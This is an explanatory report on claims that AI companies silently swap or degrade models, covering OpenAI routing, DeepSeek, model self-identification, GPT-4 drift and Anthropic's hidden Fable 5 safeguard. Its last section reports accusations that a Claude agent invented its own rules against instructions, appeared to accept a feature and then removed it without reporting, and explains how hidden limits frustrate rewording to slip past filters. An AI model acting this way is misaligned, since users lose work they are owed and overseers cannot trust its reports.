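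The most serious allegation concerned GPT-5.5 mini, a smaller and older model. *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, contains the users' evidence and the company's answer. Subscribers who paid $100 or $200 a month said they had selected GPT-5.6 Pro and received quick, poor answers. One had first complained to customer support on 10 July.

Several users had saved logs of the data passing between their browsers and OpenAI's servers. In these logs, the requested model was "gpt-5-6-pro", but the field "resolved_model_slug" contained "gpt-5-5-mini". The screen still showed the Pro model, with no warning about a limit. A subscriber to the cheaper Plus plan described the same mismatch in *ChatGPT is silently downgrading to mini models*.

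One participant in *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* gave the same difficult question to five modes of ChatGPT and ranked the answers before learning which mode had written each. Pro came last, behind even the fast Instant mode. With only one question, Pro would come last by chance one time in five. But the other four modes finished in the expected order, which would happen by chance only one time in 24, so the ranking was probably better than guesswork. The participant rightly added that a poor answer doesn't show which model wrote it.

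The logs are better evidence, though their strength depends on what "resolved" means in a field that OpenAI had not documented. One subscriber asked the company whether GPT-5.5 mini had processed the requests. Others asked whether those answers had counted against their Pro allowance and why no notice had appeared on screen.

OpenAI's staff wrote that they were looking into the matter. They answered and closed the thread some time after 22 August, at least six weeks after that first complaint to support. They said the company had worked on "improving this behaviour". They also said it might temporarily limit access to some models because of activity on an account, even a paid one, and was "unable to provide additional details about these checks". They did not say which model had answered any of the users.

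OpenAI's reply confirms part of the story, that it restricts paying accounts, and gives this as the explanation for what users in the thread had seen. Some of their experiences fit that explanation. One user, who had spent $500 on subscriptions for several accounts without success, found that a friend's account worked normally on the same device for five days, despite heavier use. In *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch*, a user stuck on GPT-5.5 mini had a banner saying that someone else might be using the account. The user had been using a VPN, which hides where a connection comes from, and turning it off did not help. An automatic check might well mistake a VPN connection for a sign of a shared or stolen account, though OpenAI has not said what its checks look for.

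Some users thought instead that OpenAI was saving computing power for new models. The account checks seem to me the more likely cause, because a general shortage would not obviously spare the friend's busier account. But the checks do not explain the label on the screen, since OpenAI can limit an account for security reasons and still tell the customer which model is answering.

OpenAI also did not deny the users' reading of the logs. If GPT-5.6 had written those answers, the company could have said so without revealing anything about its checks, and an innocent company would usually want to. I think GPT-5.5 mini probably answered at least some requests under the GPT-5.6 name, though OpenAI has not admitted it.

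An earlier complaint suggests that the labels were once more accurate. In *Web & Mobile App*, a subscriber who had chosen GPT-5.5 Pro hovered over the retry button and saw that GPT-5.3 mini had responded. In the later thread, a user said the same kind of hover text read "5.6 Sol used" on answers that the user believed came from the mini model. If the user is right, customers had lost the only sign of a switch they could see without reading network logs.

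### A replacement announced in advance

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, announced a bigger switch planned for September 2026. In its launch notice for V4.1 Flash, DeepSeek (2026) said that from 14 September it would send every request for V4 Pro, its flagship, to the new, smaller model until a V4.1 Pro was ready. It would also charge the lower Flash price. DeepSeek emailed customers the same information and invited them to compare the two models and report problems, according to a copy of the email that lionkor (2026) posted on a forum in *DeepSeek v4 Pro discontinuation (email)*.

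Technically, this resembles what the ChatGPT subscribers complained of, since requests for a large model would have gone to a smaller one under the old name. Unlike the subscribers, these customers had about four days' notice, though that is short for a business that has built a product on V4 Pro. The price cut also removed the most obvious motive for cheating, since a million tokens of output at peak hours would have cost $1.20 instead of $3.96.

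DeepSeek exaggerated when its email claimed that V4.1 Flash had surpassed V4 Pro on "all key metrics", including performance. Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026), a guide from a company that sells access to AI models, lists DeepSeek's own benchmark results. V4.1 Flash did better on most programming tasks, but when neither model could use tools, it scored 36.8 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and V4 Pro scored 42.7. Customers who relied on V4 Pro for such questions could see this in the published scores before the switch. Both models also have public weights, so anyone with enough hardware could run the comparison without DeepSeek's help.

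The switch never happened. According to Yotta Labs, DeepSeek changed its documentation before the deadline to say that V4 Pro would continue at its existing price. The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* had reported the original plan as settled. Someone who read only that article and then got a bad answer from V4 Pro would have had a respectable source for believing, wrongly, that Flash had written it.

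DeepSeek did start serving new weights under an existing name the following month. From 17 October, requests for "deepseek-flash" went to an updated version called Flash-1017. The company published the new version's scores and weights, so customers could find out what had changed.

### First statements and later ones

As far as anyone has shown, almost none of the companies' first statements in these cases were outright lies. Most were narrower than the complaint. Anthropic counted requests, while users cared about how many people had bad sessions. It later vouched for its API when the problem was in Claude Code. OpenAI announced help for people in acute distress, then routed emotional conversations in general to a different model. Someone who read each statement broadly would have come to believe something false, though the company could still have defended its wording.

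How soon the truth came out depended largely on what evidence users had. When users found a model's name in network data, OpenAI and Cursor confirmed the main point within days. When users had only the impression that answers were worse, Anthropic took about six weeks in 2025 and seven in 2026 to explain fully. Part of that delay was unavoidable, because tracing an intermittent bug takes far longer than looking up a routing rule. The GPT-5.5 mini case is an exception. Users had names from the network data by July, but OpenAI has still not said plainly what the names meant.

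These cases cannot show how common silent changes are. They became known because a bug produced visible nonsense, a server sent a revealing name to the browser, or a company chose to explain itself, as Anthropic did when it described Fable 5's hidden safeguard in the system card. If a developer swapped one good model for another that was slightly cheaper and removed the name from its network data, the change might never become known.

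In the table, intent is the company's own account unless the entry says otherwise.

| Case | Type of change | Intent | Source of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, April 2025 | Different version in a public ranking | Deliberate | Small print, then outside researchers and the ranking's operators |
| Claude, August–September 2025 | Accidental faults | None | User complaints, then the company's investigation |
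| GPT-4o, September 2025 | Substitution for some messages | Deliberate, for safety | General notice, then network data found by users and a staff statement |
| Composer 2, March 2026 | Undisclosed base model | Omission, later called a mistake | Identifier found by a user, then company confirmation |
| Claude Code, March–April 2026 | Changed settings and a bug | Settings deliberate, damage unintended | Notice for the effort change; complaints and an investigation for the rest |
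| GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning, July 2026 | Alleged change of setting | Unknown | Users' claims and an ambiguous staff post |
| GPT-5.6 Sol context window, July 2026 | Changed setting | Deliberate, described as temporary | Staff posts on X |
| GPT-5.5 mini, July–August 2026 | Probable substitution on restricted accounts | Restrictions deliberate; wrong label unexplained | Users' network logs and a partial company reply |
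| DeepSeek V4 Pro, September 2026 | Announced replacement, cancelled | Deliberate | Company notice and email in advance |

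## When have claims of a secret swap been wrong or unproven?

People have noticed changes that companies later confirmed, but they have also been certain of swaps based on evidence that an unchanged model was just as likely to produce.

### Bad luck in a large crowd

Suppose a model completes 80% of the tasks people give it, and a million users each give it ten tasks a week. Users average eight successes, but by chance about 3.3% of them, or roughly 33,000 people, get five or fewer. From one week to the next, about 12,000 users drop from nine or ten successes to five or fewer, so the model seems to them to have suddenly gotten much worse even though it hasn't changed.

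Over twelve weeks, about a third of users have at least one week that bad. The true share is probably higher, because this calculation treats tasks as independent. Real tasks come in projects, and someone who spends a week on an awkward piece of software may see the model fail repeatedly for the same reason.

A bad week is still some evidence of a decline for the user who had it. If the model now completed only 70% of tasks, about 15% of users would get five or fewer successes, roughly 4.6 times as many as without the decline. A user who had put the chance of such a decline at 20% could reasonably raise it to about 53%, provided the week was chosen in advance. If the user is remembering the worst of twelve weeks, the estimate should rise only to about 39%, because many users of an unchanged model would also have a bad week to remember.

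People who only read about other users' bad weeks learn even less. If one unlucky user in a hundred posts a complaint, there will be about 330 complaints a week with an unchanged model and about 1,500 with the declining one. Someone who sees twenty of them on a forum's front page can't tell whether the model has declined. About 107,000 users had ten successes out of ten, but hardly any of them will claim that the company secretly improved the model.

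The AI Downside's *'Gotten Lazy'* (2026), from a website that documents what is wrong with AI, gathered a week of such complaints in August 2026. Reddit users said that Perplexity had grown lazy, that some providers were serving a weakened DeepSeek, and that Claude had become terse. Others complained about tighter usage limits on Codex and about Google abandoning a Gemini model they liked. Usage limits are much easier to check than laziness, so mixing the two makes the vaguer complaints look better supported than they are. Several rival companies are unlikely to have weakened their models in the same week, but they have so many users that people probably complain about all of them every week.

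Results can also get worse because people's tasks change. When OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex in October 2025, it found no single large cause of a steady decline, but a growing share of sessions used compaction, in which the model summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. Tests showed that performance fell with each compaction. Users were also connecting more outside tools to Codex, although OpenAI's tests showed that it performed better with simple setups. Someone who trusts a model with bigger jobs after a good first month may therefore get worse results from the same weights.

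But the investigation also found real faults. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. OpenAI missed at least one other fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the user johnzfitch traced it to a security change that had reached customers on 1 October, a month before OpenAI published its findings. OpenAI fixed the fault in January 2026, after johnzfitch had supplied the cause and measurements. A company can therefore investigate carefully, honestly report that it found no major problem, and still miss a fault its users have noticed.

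Fading novelty is harder to measure. In July 2023, Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 was getting weaker and thought people were noticing more of its flaws as the novelty wore off. New users tend to try a few impressive things, but with regular use they find out where the model fails, so their opinion of it can drop even if its performance stays the same. The placebo experiments also suggest that people may perceive a difference just because they expect one. None of this shows that a particular complaint is wrong, because a model can get worse while its novelty fades.

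### Asking the model what it is

Many users try to check whether a model has been swapped by asking it for its name or its knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends. In *Are You Getting the Model You Paid For?*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user did this in the chat window of the company's documentation site. When the user selected Claude Sonnet 4.5, the answers identified the model as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gave a cutoff of April 2024. GPT-5 nano seemed to be GPT-4.1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed to be Gemini 1.0 Pro. The user concluded that Cursor was quietly serving older models, and asked whether customers were paying for the model they had selected or the one they got.

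Cursor replied that it forwards each request to the selected model and would "categorically" never do otherwise, but a company that was swapping models could say the same. Another participant offered better evidence by asking Claude Haiku 4.5 the same question through Anthropic's own API. That model also said it was Sonnet 3.5. A third person got the same wrong name from Sonnet 4.5 through OpenRouter, a different reseller. These tests don't prove that Cursor served the right model, but they show that models can give the wrong name when Cursor isn't involved.

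A model has no access to its own name unless someone supplies it. Developers gather the training text before a model is released, so the text contains little or nothing about that model and a lot about older ones. In *Sonnet-4 is Sonnet-3.5*, an earlier thread about the same problem, Cursor explained that Claude 4's training data had included information about Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Consumer apps usually solve this by putting the right name in the system prompt. An API request may not include a system prompt, in which case the model gives whichever name its training makes most likely.

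A wrong name is weak evidence of a swap if the genuine model often gives that name too. Suppose the genuine new model gives an older model's name 80% of the time when it has no system prompt, and the older model gives its own name 95% of the time. Seeing the older name would then raise the estimated probability of a swap from 20% to only about 23%. The right name is also weak evidence that no swap occurred, because a provider could add one sentence to the system prompt telling the substitute what to call itself.

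Repeatedly asking a model which model it is provides less evidence of a swap than it seems to. In *Claude Opus shows as "Claude Sonnet 4" when asked about model identity*, a thread about Google's programming tool Antigravity, a user accepted that models sometimes guess their identity but remained suspicious because the model now confidently said it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet every time. A model that has learned a wrong name from its training text will also give that name consistently, so its repeated answers are not independent evidence.

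In *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found the same confusion in seven of 27 models, which misrepresented their identity when asked who they were. One well-known case was Spark, a model made by the Chinese company iFlytek. It appeared to say that OpenAI had developed it, and it sent a user who wanted its API to an OpenAI page. People suspected that Spark was ChatGPT under another name, which iFlytek denied.

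Li and colleagues tested this kind of suspicion by comparing the models' answers to other prompts. Versions of the same model gave similar patterns of answers, while the confused models differed clearly from the models they claimed to be. The researchers concluded that the confused models had made up their identities and were not copies. This is good evidence against simple relabelling, but weaker evidence about whether a developer had trained its model partly on another model's answers, which could also teach it the wrong name.

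In a survey by the same team, people lost more trust in a model when it misidentified itself than when it made logical errors. More than 49% said they were disappointed in the developer, and some took the mistake for plagiarism.

Newer models are better at naming their family than their exact version. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested four reasoning models on identity questions: OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Claude Sonnet 4. The models gave the correct family, such as Claude or Gemini, in 314 of 320 trials, but never their exact name. The Cursor complaint fits this pattern, since each model named the right family but an older version. So if a user selects Claude and the model keeps identifying itself as Gemini, that is worth looking into. But a company that wanted to save money would probably swap in a smaller or older model from the same family,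 and a model's account of itself is least reliable for detecting that kind of swap.

A model's knowledge is better evidence of its identity than its descriptions of itself. If it can describe an event from late 2024 without searching the web, its training did not end in April 2024, even if it gives that date as its cutoff. *Forty Questions* (2026) reports that one-word answers to ordinary questions with no bearing on identity were enough to identify all ten models the researchers had queried under code names.

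### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In the spring and summer of 2023, many regular users became convinced that GPT-4 had got worse. According to a popular rumour, OpenAI had weakened it to cut computing costs. OpenAI clearly denied this, but the people who believed the rumour took the denial as an attempt to make them doubt their own experience.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), a study by three researchers at Stanford and Berkeley, then seemed to prove them right. It compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. In the first version of the study, the researchers asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and its accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* called this a complete reversal.

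The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor noticed that all 500 numbers in the original test were prime. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, they describe rerunning the test with 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version had nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always "composite". On the original test, always answering "prime" scores 100% and always answering "composite" scores zero, although neither requires the ability to distinguish the two. They considered both versions equally bad at the task.

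Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own. On the mixed set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, a much smaller drop than before but still a large one. That drop is hard to reconcile with the two versions being equally bad, since guessing would give each about 50%.

The choice of composite numbers probably explains much of the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor left out any number with a factor below 30, so that a model couldn't succeed by looking at the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about four fifths of which are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March version could apparently identify many of these easy ones and guessed "prime" for the hard ones. The June version labeled about 99% of all the numbers composite.

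By June, GPT-4 had mostly stopped working through the problem, even though the prompts asked it to think step by step. Its average response fell from 638 characters in March to 3.9 in June, about the length of "[No]". Without that instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so most of the gap between them depended on whether the model followed the instruction.

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that changed behaviour is different from lost capability. A model acquires its capabilities in a long and expensive first stage of training that the developer never repeats. Developers regularly do cheaper training afterwards, which shapes how the model responds. With the right prompt, the June version might have been able to do what the March version did. They make a similar point about the study's programming test, which checked whether an answer would run exactly as written.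 The newer GPT-4 had started to add text around its code, so it failed even where the code might have been correct.

I think Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the study did not show lost capability, but the objection about prime numbers does not apply to all of its results. Chen and colleagues also asked how many "happy numbers" (numbers defined by adding up the squares of their digits) lay in a given range, and the right answer varied from question to question. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, again as its answers became much shorter. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves wrote that it is little comfort to frustrated users that an ability still exists if their old prompts no longer bring it out.

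None of this supported the rumour of deliberate cost-cutting. Chen and colleagues compared two dated snapshots that OpenAI offered openly through its API, so their study could not have detected a secret change to a model that kept the same name. Zaharia confirmed that he and his colleagues were not alleging deliberate degradation. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, improved from 49.6% to 76.2% on the same mixed set of numbers over the same months, which would be surprising if OpenAI were making models worse to save money. Users were right that GPT-4 behaved differently, but nobody has produced evidence for the motive some of them suggested. The same thing happened in April 2026, when people speculated that Anthropic was weakening Claude to free computing power for its Mythos model, as Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported.

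OpenAI had made the speculation easier by not providing release notes. Willison complained at the time that this might be "the biggest story here", since nobody can build dependable software on a model that changes without documentation.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet in August 2024

A year later, a Reddit user wrote that Anthropic's Claude had "absolutely got dumbed down recently", forgot tasks quickly and struggled with basic programming. Many others agreed. The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not* describes the dispute and notes that users had made similar complaints that April.

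Willison quotes Jason Clinton of Anthropic, who argued in April that a decline was impossible because tens of thousands of identical servers all loaded the same model file, which never changed, and the randomness setting had not changed either. "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen," Clinton wrote. This may well have been accurate about the weights, but it was too confident as a general assurance, because in 2025 Anthropic's routing and compiler faults made answers worse without altering the model file.

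The August reply was more careful. In a statement that Willison (2024) reproduced on 26 August, Alex Albert, who handled Anthropic's relations with programmers, said that an initial investigation "does not show any widespread issues" and that the company had made no changes to "the 3.5 Sonnet model or inference pipeline". The inference pipeline is the software that runs the model. Albert also asked users to report any specific problems they could repeat. His denial was specific enough that a leaked record could have contradicted it. It did not cover the system prompt used in the chat app, but Anthropic now began publishing its system prompts, so users could read the instructions the app gave the model.

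Outsiders also had some evidence. The makers of Aider, a programming tool that works with many companies' models, had been running the same benchmark on Claude 3.5 Sonnet since its launch, usually to test small changes to their own prompts. Aider's *Sonnet seems as good as ever* (2024) plots every comparable run. Scores typically varied by about 2% between identical runs, with no sign of a notable decline.

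Aider's earlier runs predated the complaints, so nobody could have picked them to fit an argument. That makes its graph much better evidence than a few disappointing answers saved after a rumour has started. But Aider acknowledged that the runs went through the API and would have missed a change to the web chat, which drew the angriest complaints. One Reddit user insisted that "something is going on in the Web UI" and was tired of hearing otherwise.

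If Anthropic had replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet everywhere with a much weaker model, Aider's benchmark would probably have shown it. The benchmark would have missed a fault limited to the chat app, and no public evidence rules that out. I think the complaints more likely than not came from chance, habit and users encouraging one another, but the case is unproven and will probably stay that way, because nobody can now test the chat app as it was in August 2024.

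A year later, Willison (2025) said that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. He was reporting on a valid one, after a faulty update had degraded Claude Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours.

### "Opus is just Sonnet"

Anthropic sells Opus as a larger and more expensive model than Sonnet. In *The Laziest Conspiracy in AI*, the pseudonymous blogger The Cynical Nerd reports that people on X were claiming in February 2026 that "Opus is just Sonnet", meaning that Anthropic was selling the cheaper model under the more expensive one's name. The blogger doesn't name anyone who spread the claim and says there is no evidence for it.

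Two products can have different safeguards and still be the same model, as with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which have the same weights. This weakens The Cynical Nerd's main rebuttal, made a few months before those two were released, that Opus and Sonnet must be different models because they fall under different safety requirements.

The blogger also argues, more convincingly, that to keep such a secret Anthropic would have had to mislead independent testers and government bodies that evaluated the models separately, and to trust that nobody involved would notice or talk. The rumour is easier to test than most. Anyone with API access, including people who believed the rumour, could have sent the same few hundred hard problems to both model names, paying only for the requests. If both names ran the same weights with the same settings, the scores should differ only by chance.

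The blogger suggests that some people who repeated the claim were joking or seeking attention, and that others were loyal to a rival. Anthropic had just run advertisements mocking ads in AI products, soon after OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT. The blogger also suggests that such posts could hurt Anthropic with investors. These explanations are plausible, but they are speculation based on who might benefit, which is also how people come to believe that a company has swapped its model.

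The rumour may be the closest case here to a false allegation of a double. The person who complained about Cursor gave steps for repeating the test and asked others to try it, which suggests an honest mistake. Someone who jokes that "Opus is just Sonnet" without caring whether it is true meets the definition even if they mean no harm, and readers who miss the joke may repeat it as fact.

### Has anyone organised such claims?

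There is no publicly documented case of a rival, a government or an investor running an organised campaign to spread false claims that an AI model had been swapped. The nearest cases involve other accusations.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has similarly accused other companies of having "astroturfed" OpenAI, meaning that they had faked spontaneous public opinion about it, but he gave no example. He made the accusation in a September 2025 post, reported by Fortune (2025), after reading a Reddit thread full of praise for Codex. He wrote that he assumed the thread was "all fake/bots", even though he knew Codex was growing quickly. He also offered more innocent explanations for why it looked fake: real people have picked up the habits of AI writing, heavy internet users tend to change their minds together, and social networks reward extreme opinions. The same habits could make a wave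 of sincere complaints about a model look coordinated.

Government-linked operations against AI companies are better documented. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes a network of apparently fake X accounts that began posting in late 2025, claiming that their ChatGPT data had been compromised and their lives had suffered as a result. OpenAI linked the network to ChatGPT accounts, probably based in China, that had produced comments and cartoons about American technology policy. The X accounts had few or no followers, most of their posts got little or no response, and OpenAI found no sign that the story had spread beyond X.

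OpenAI predictably called the allegations "entirely false". There is also evidence that the accounts were fake, though their story could still be true. Many had opened at about the same time, accounts from both groups quoted the same post within a few hours of each other, and X appears to have suspended them for its own reasons. A second operation, recorded in the OECD's *Chinese AI-Driven Bot Farm Manipulates US AI Policy Debate on X* (2026), tried to turn Americans against AI data centres, and neither operation was about which model was answering.

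The false story about stolen data resembles a claim of a secret swap in that ordinary users can't check either. Whoever ran those accounts was willing to attack an AI company with such a story and could presumably make claims about swapped models too, but nobody has yet shown that they did.

The lack of a known case is only modest evidence that none exists. OpenAI could trace part of the Chinese network because some of its members used ChatGPT. It would not have that advantage against a competitor's marketing firm or an investor with a few dozen Reddit accounts. With 33,000 disappointed users in every million, a campaign could repost the angriest sincere complaints from real customers without inventing any.

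## What happened when Anthropic denied that Claude sabotages research work?

In November 2026, several developers accused Claude of secretly damaging their machine learning projects. Anthropic's spokesperson denied it, and nobody has proved the accusation. But in June, the company had released a model with a safeguard that deliberately weakened some answers about AI development without telling the user, which is similar to what the developers alleged.

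### Fable 5's hidden safeguard

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with a 319-page system card. Page 13 described a safeguard against requests for help developing frontier language models, such as help with pretraining (the long first stage of training), systems that spread training across many machines, and AI chip design. Anthropic has since replaced the passage, but the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert preserved much of it in his Interconnects post *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

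Fable 5's other new safeguards, such as those for cybersecurity and biology, worked openly. For frontier AI development, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 "will not fall back to a different model". Instead, it would keep answering, but less well.

Anthropic named altered prompts, light retraining and steering vectors as possible methods. Steering vectors are sets of numbers that software adds to a model's internal calculations as it writes, to change its behaviour in a chosen way.

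Weakening a model without visible signs is hard. In the revised system card, Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the limitation caused repeated reasoning failures and signs of apparent distress in deployed copies of Mythos 5. The version it launched did not increase the signs of distress. People may therefore notice a poorly made hidden limitation, but a well-made one produces answers that just look mediocre.

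Some news reports described the safeguard wrongly. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* said that Fable 5 quietly rerouted requests to a lesser model and that the documentation did not disclose this. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, also described a switch to a less capable model. According to the original system card, there was no switch, so the safeguard was a hidden limitation rather than a substitution. A user who searched the network data for another model's name, as some ChatGPT users have done, would have found nothing, because Fable 5 was answering. The documentation did disclose the policy, which is how the critics learned of it.

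### Reasons for hiding it, and objections

Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up AI development, and especially about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own without comparable safeguards. It admitted it was uncertain how severe these risks were. Its terms of service already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, but it wanted a technical barrier against the people most willing to break them. After the protests, it also cited national security. A spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and that Claude should not help adversaries optimise their own chips.

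These are reasons for limiting Claude's help, and the passage gave no separate reason for keeping the limit invisible. An obvious one is that visible refusals help people get around a filter. Suppose each rewording of a forbidden request has a 20% chance of slipping through. Someone who sees every refusal and tries ten rewordings will succeed about 89% of the time, but they may never try a second wording if the first gets a plausible but poor answer.

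Anthropic had published the policy, so a serious competitor knew that it might get weakened answers and could check them by running the suggested code or asking another model. Those checks take staff and computing power, which a student or a small nonprofit may not have. The secrecy would therefore probably have worked best on users like these, whom Anthropic had the least reason to fear.

Secrecy also makes a filter's mistakes hard to correct. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that when Fable 5 was asked "What is protein?" on 10 June, one of the visible safeguards downgraded the request. The mistake was obvious, and the same question soon got a normal answer. If the hidden safeguard had misread a student's exercise on neural networks, the student would have received a bad answer with no sign of a filtering error to report.

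Anthropic expected the hidden safeguard to affect fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to the passage Willison quotes. But researchers couldn't find out whether it affected them. Critics said, either to Understanding AI's author or in public writing, that academics would no longer be able to benchmark the model properly, because a test of its research skills might measure a weakened version.

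In Interconnects, Lambert argued that a model counts as misaligned if it becomes less capable without notifying its user. He asked why Anthropic did not use a visible classifier, as it did for biology. He said a possible next step would be a model that silently manipulates a workplace when it classifies people's use of AI as unsafe, but stressed that Anthropic had not taken that step.

Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, thought the restriction would hold back AI work on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy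 supported the argument that AI safety is hype that laboratories use to justify monopolistic behaviour.

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep other frontier developers from using Fable 5, even if some of those reasons were competitive, but he called keeping the restriction secret a serious mistake. This seems right, because customers who don't know an answer was deliberately weakened pay for it and may build on it, when a refusal would have let them go elsewhere.

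### The reversal

Anthropic backed down late on 10 June, the day after the release. It apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", the phrase it had used in the spring about Claude Code's lower effort setting. Flagged requests would now get the same visible fallback or refusal as cybersecurity requests.

The restriction stayed in place. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false alarms while the company refined its classifiers. The change therefore met Lambert's request for a visible classifier but did not help Howard or Neyshabur. Lambert praised the speed of the change but said it did not fully restore trust.

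On 11 June Anthropic rewrote the system card and recorded the change in the card's changelog. From then on, two versions were in circulation, and the old one caused problems in November.

The episode also made an earlier assurance less credible. Anthropic had told Claude Code users in the spring that it never intentionally degrades its models, but in June it launched a safeguard designed to make some answers worse. Readers now have reason to ask which requests a similar assurance covers.

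### New limits and new accusations

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November with a different kind of limit. According to the launch post, quoted in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026), the company had held back the research skills that could most directly accelerate AI development during training. The new models were about as good as the older Opus 5.5 in areas such as improving language model architectures and optimising kernels (small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip).

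Anthropic wrote that the training changes did not affect programming or traditional machine learning research, and that it did not alter these capabilities when serving the model. It said that requests on a few topics, including kernels for certain unusual chips, would openly fall back to Opus 5.

A limit of this kind is in the weights, so every user gets the same model and outsiders can measure the result. Breunig notes that Fable 5.2 scores below GLM-5.3, a rival model, on benchmarks of AI development. Anthropic had announced a weakness in this area, so a low score is not evidence of a hidden one.

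On 24 November Pietro Schirano, a developer and former Anthropic contractor, posted on X that Claude models will "try to sabotage the work at every stage" of machine learning research. The post drew nearly 3 million views, according to MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026). Schirano said he had written a skill, a reusable set of instructions for an AI agent, called "DoNotSabotage", which passed Claude's work to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Google's Gemini Neon. He also said that when he confronted Claude about a mistake, it would admit the mistake but never explain it.

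Edwin Arbus, the Anthropic spokesperson, answered the next day that "we don't degrade answers about AI research at serving time". He mentioned the training limits on Fable 5.2, asked for details and offered to talk by phone. Schirano seems to have accepted, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic否认Claude受过破坏工作训练* (2026), a Chinese account of TechCrunch's reporting. Neither man has published the outcome.

Two more accusations followed on 27 November. A developer who posts as Astropulse showed the output of two image models trained on his own work. The one built with Claude looked worse after 24,000 training steps than the one built with Gemini Neon after 4,000. He then had Neon audit his other projects and reported that Claude had "spiked every codebase it touched", and that removing its changes made his software run 1.6 times faster.

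The other accuser was Jake Kozloski, head of the dating company Keeper AI. He wrote that Claude had "silently added rules to ignore users' explicit skin-tone preferences" and had deliberately spoiled a model for estimating IQ. He published excerpts from the company's Claude and Slack logs. According to *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (Pearl, 2026), the excerpts appear to show that a Claude agent made a rule for itself that contradicted its instructions, seemed to agree to add the feature the staff wanted, then removed it without reporting it.

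### What Arbus denied and admitted

That night Arbus published a longer reply. "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work," he wrote. He said Claude made mistakes, which other AI agents might spot, but he did not consider them sabotage. He admitted that Anthropic had used invisible safeguards on some language model research for two days in June, and called that a mistake. He said people were now sharing screenshots of an outdated Fable 5 system card.

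He was right that the screenshots showed a policy Anthropic had dropped five months earlier, and they would have misled any reader who took them for current rules. But they were still evidence of what the company had once been willing to do.

Arbus suggested that many of the complaints were about "overcaution", in which Claude "gets overly attached to rules it makes for itself during long-running tasks". Users could ask Claude to list and remove such rules. KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026) reports that he said the problem also occurred outside machine learning and in Opus 5.5, which did not have the new training limits.

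Arbus's denial and Kozloski's accusation could both be true, because Arbus was talking about what Anthropic had trained Claude to do and Kozloski about what Claude did. If the logs are accurate, Claude appeared to accept an instruction, then undid it without saying so. Most people would call that sabotage, whether or not anyone at Anthropic wanted it to happen. "Overcaution" is a mild word for this behavior, which is also close to the silent manipulation that Lambert had warned about in June.

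### How good is the evidence?

Kozloski's logs are the most informative evidence because they record a sequence of actions and their times. But he chose the excerpts, and they are poor evidence for Schirano's claim about AI research because the dispute was over race and skin colour in a dating service. An agent that resists sorting people by race may be following its training on discrimination, and its resistance would have given Anthropic no advantage over a competitor.

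Astropulse's comparison does concern machine learning, but it does not show what went wrong. The number of training steps is a poor measure of effort because each step can use any number of images. A run of 4,000 steps with 64 images each processes 256,000 images, more than the 192,000 processed in 24,000 steps with 8 images each. The two projects could also have differed in their settings or starting code. Even if Neon won a single fair contest, it might just have been better at this job.

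A proper test would give both models the same starting files many times and have someone grade the results without knowing which model produced them. It would also include equally hard work outside AI research. If Claude did worse than the other model only on AI research, that would support the accusation, though the announced training limits could also make it do worse on kernels and architectures.

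The audit is weaker evidence than it seems. Astropulse had set out to check an accusation of sabotage, and an AI model asked to find sabotage is likely to report some. Suppose it reports deliberate damage in 95% of sabotaged projects and in 70% of projects that are only clumsy. Its report should then raise a 20% suspicion of sabotage to only about 25%. A finding of sabotage in every project suggests that the auditor would report it in almost any code. Astropulse could have tested this by giving Neon some code written by people, or by Neon itself, without naming the author.

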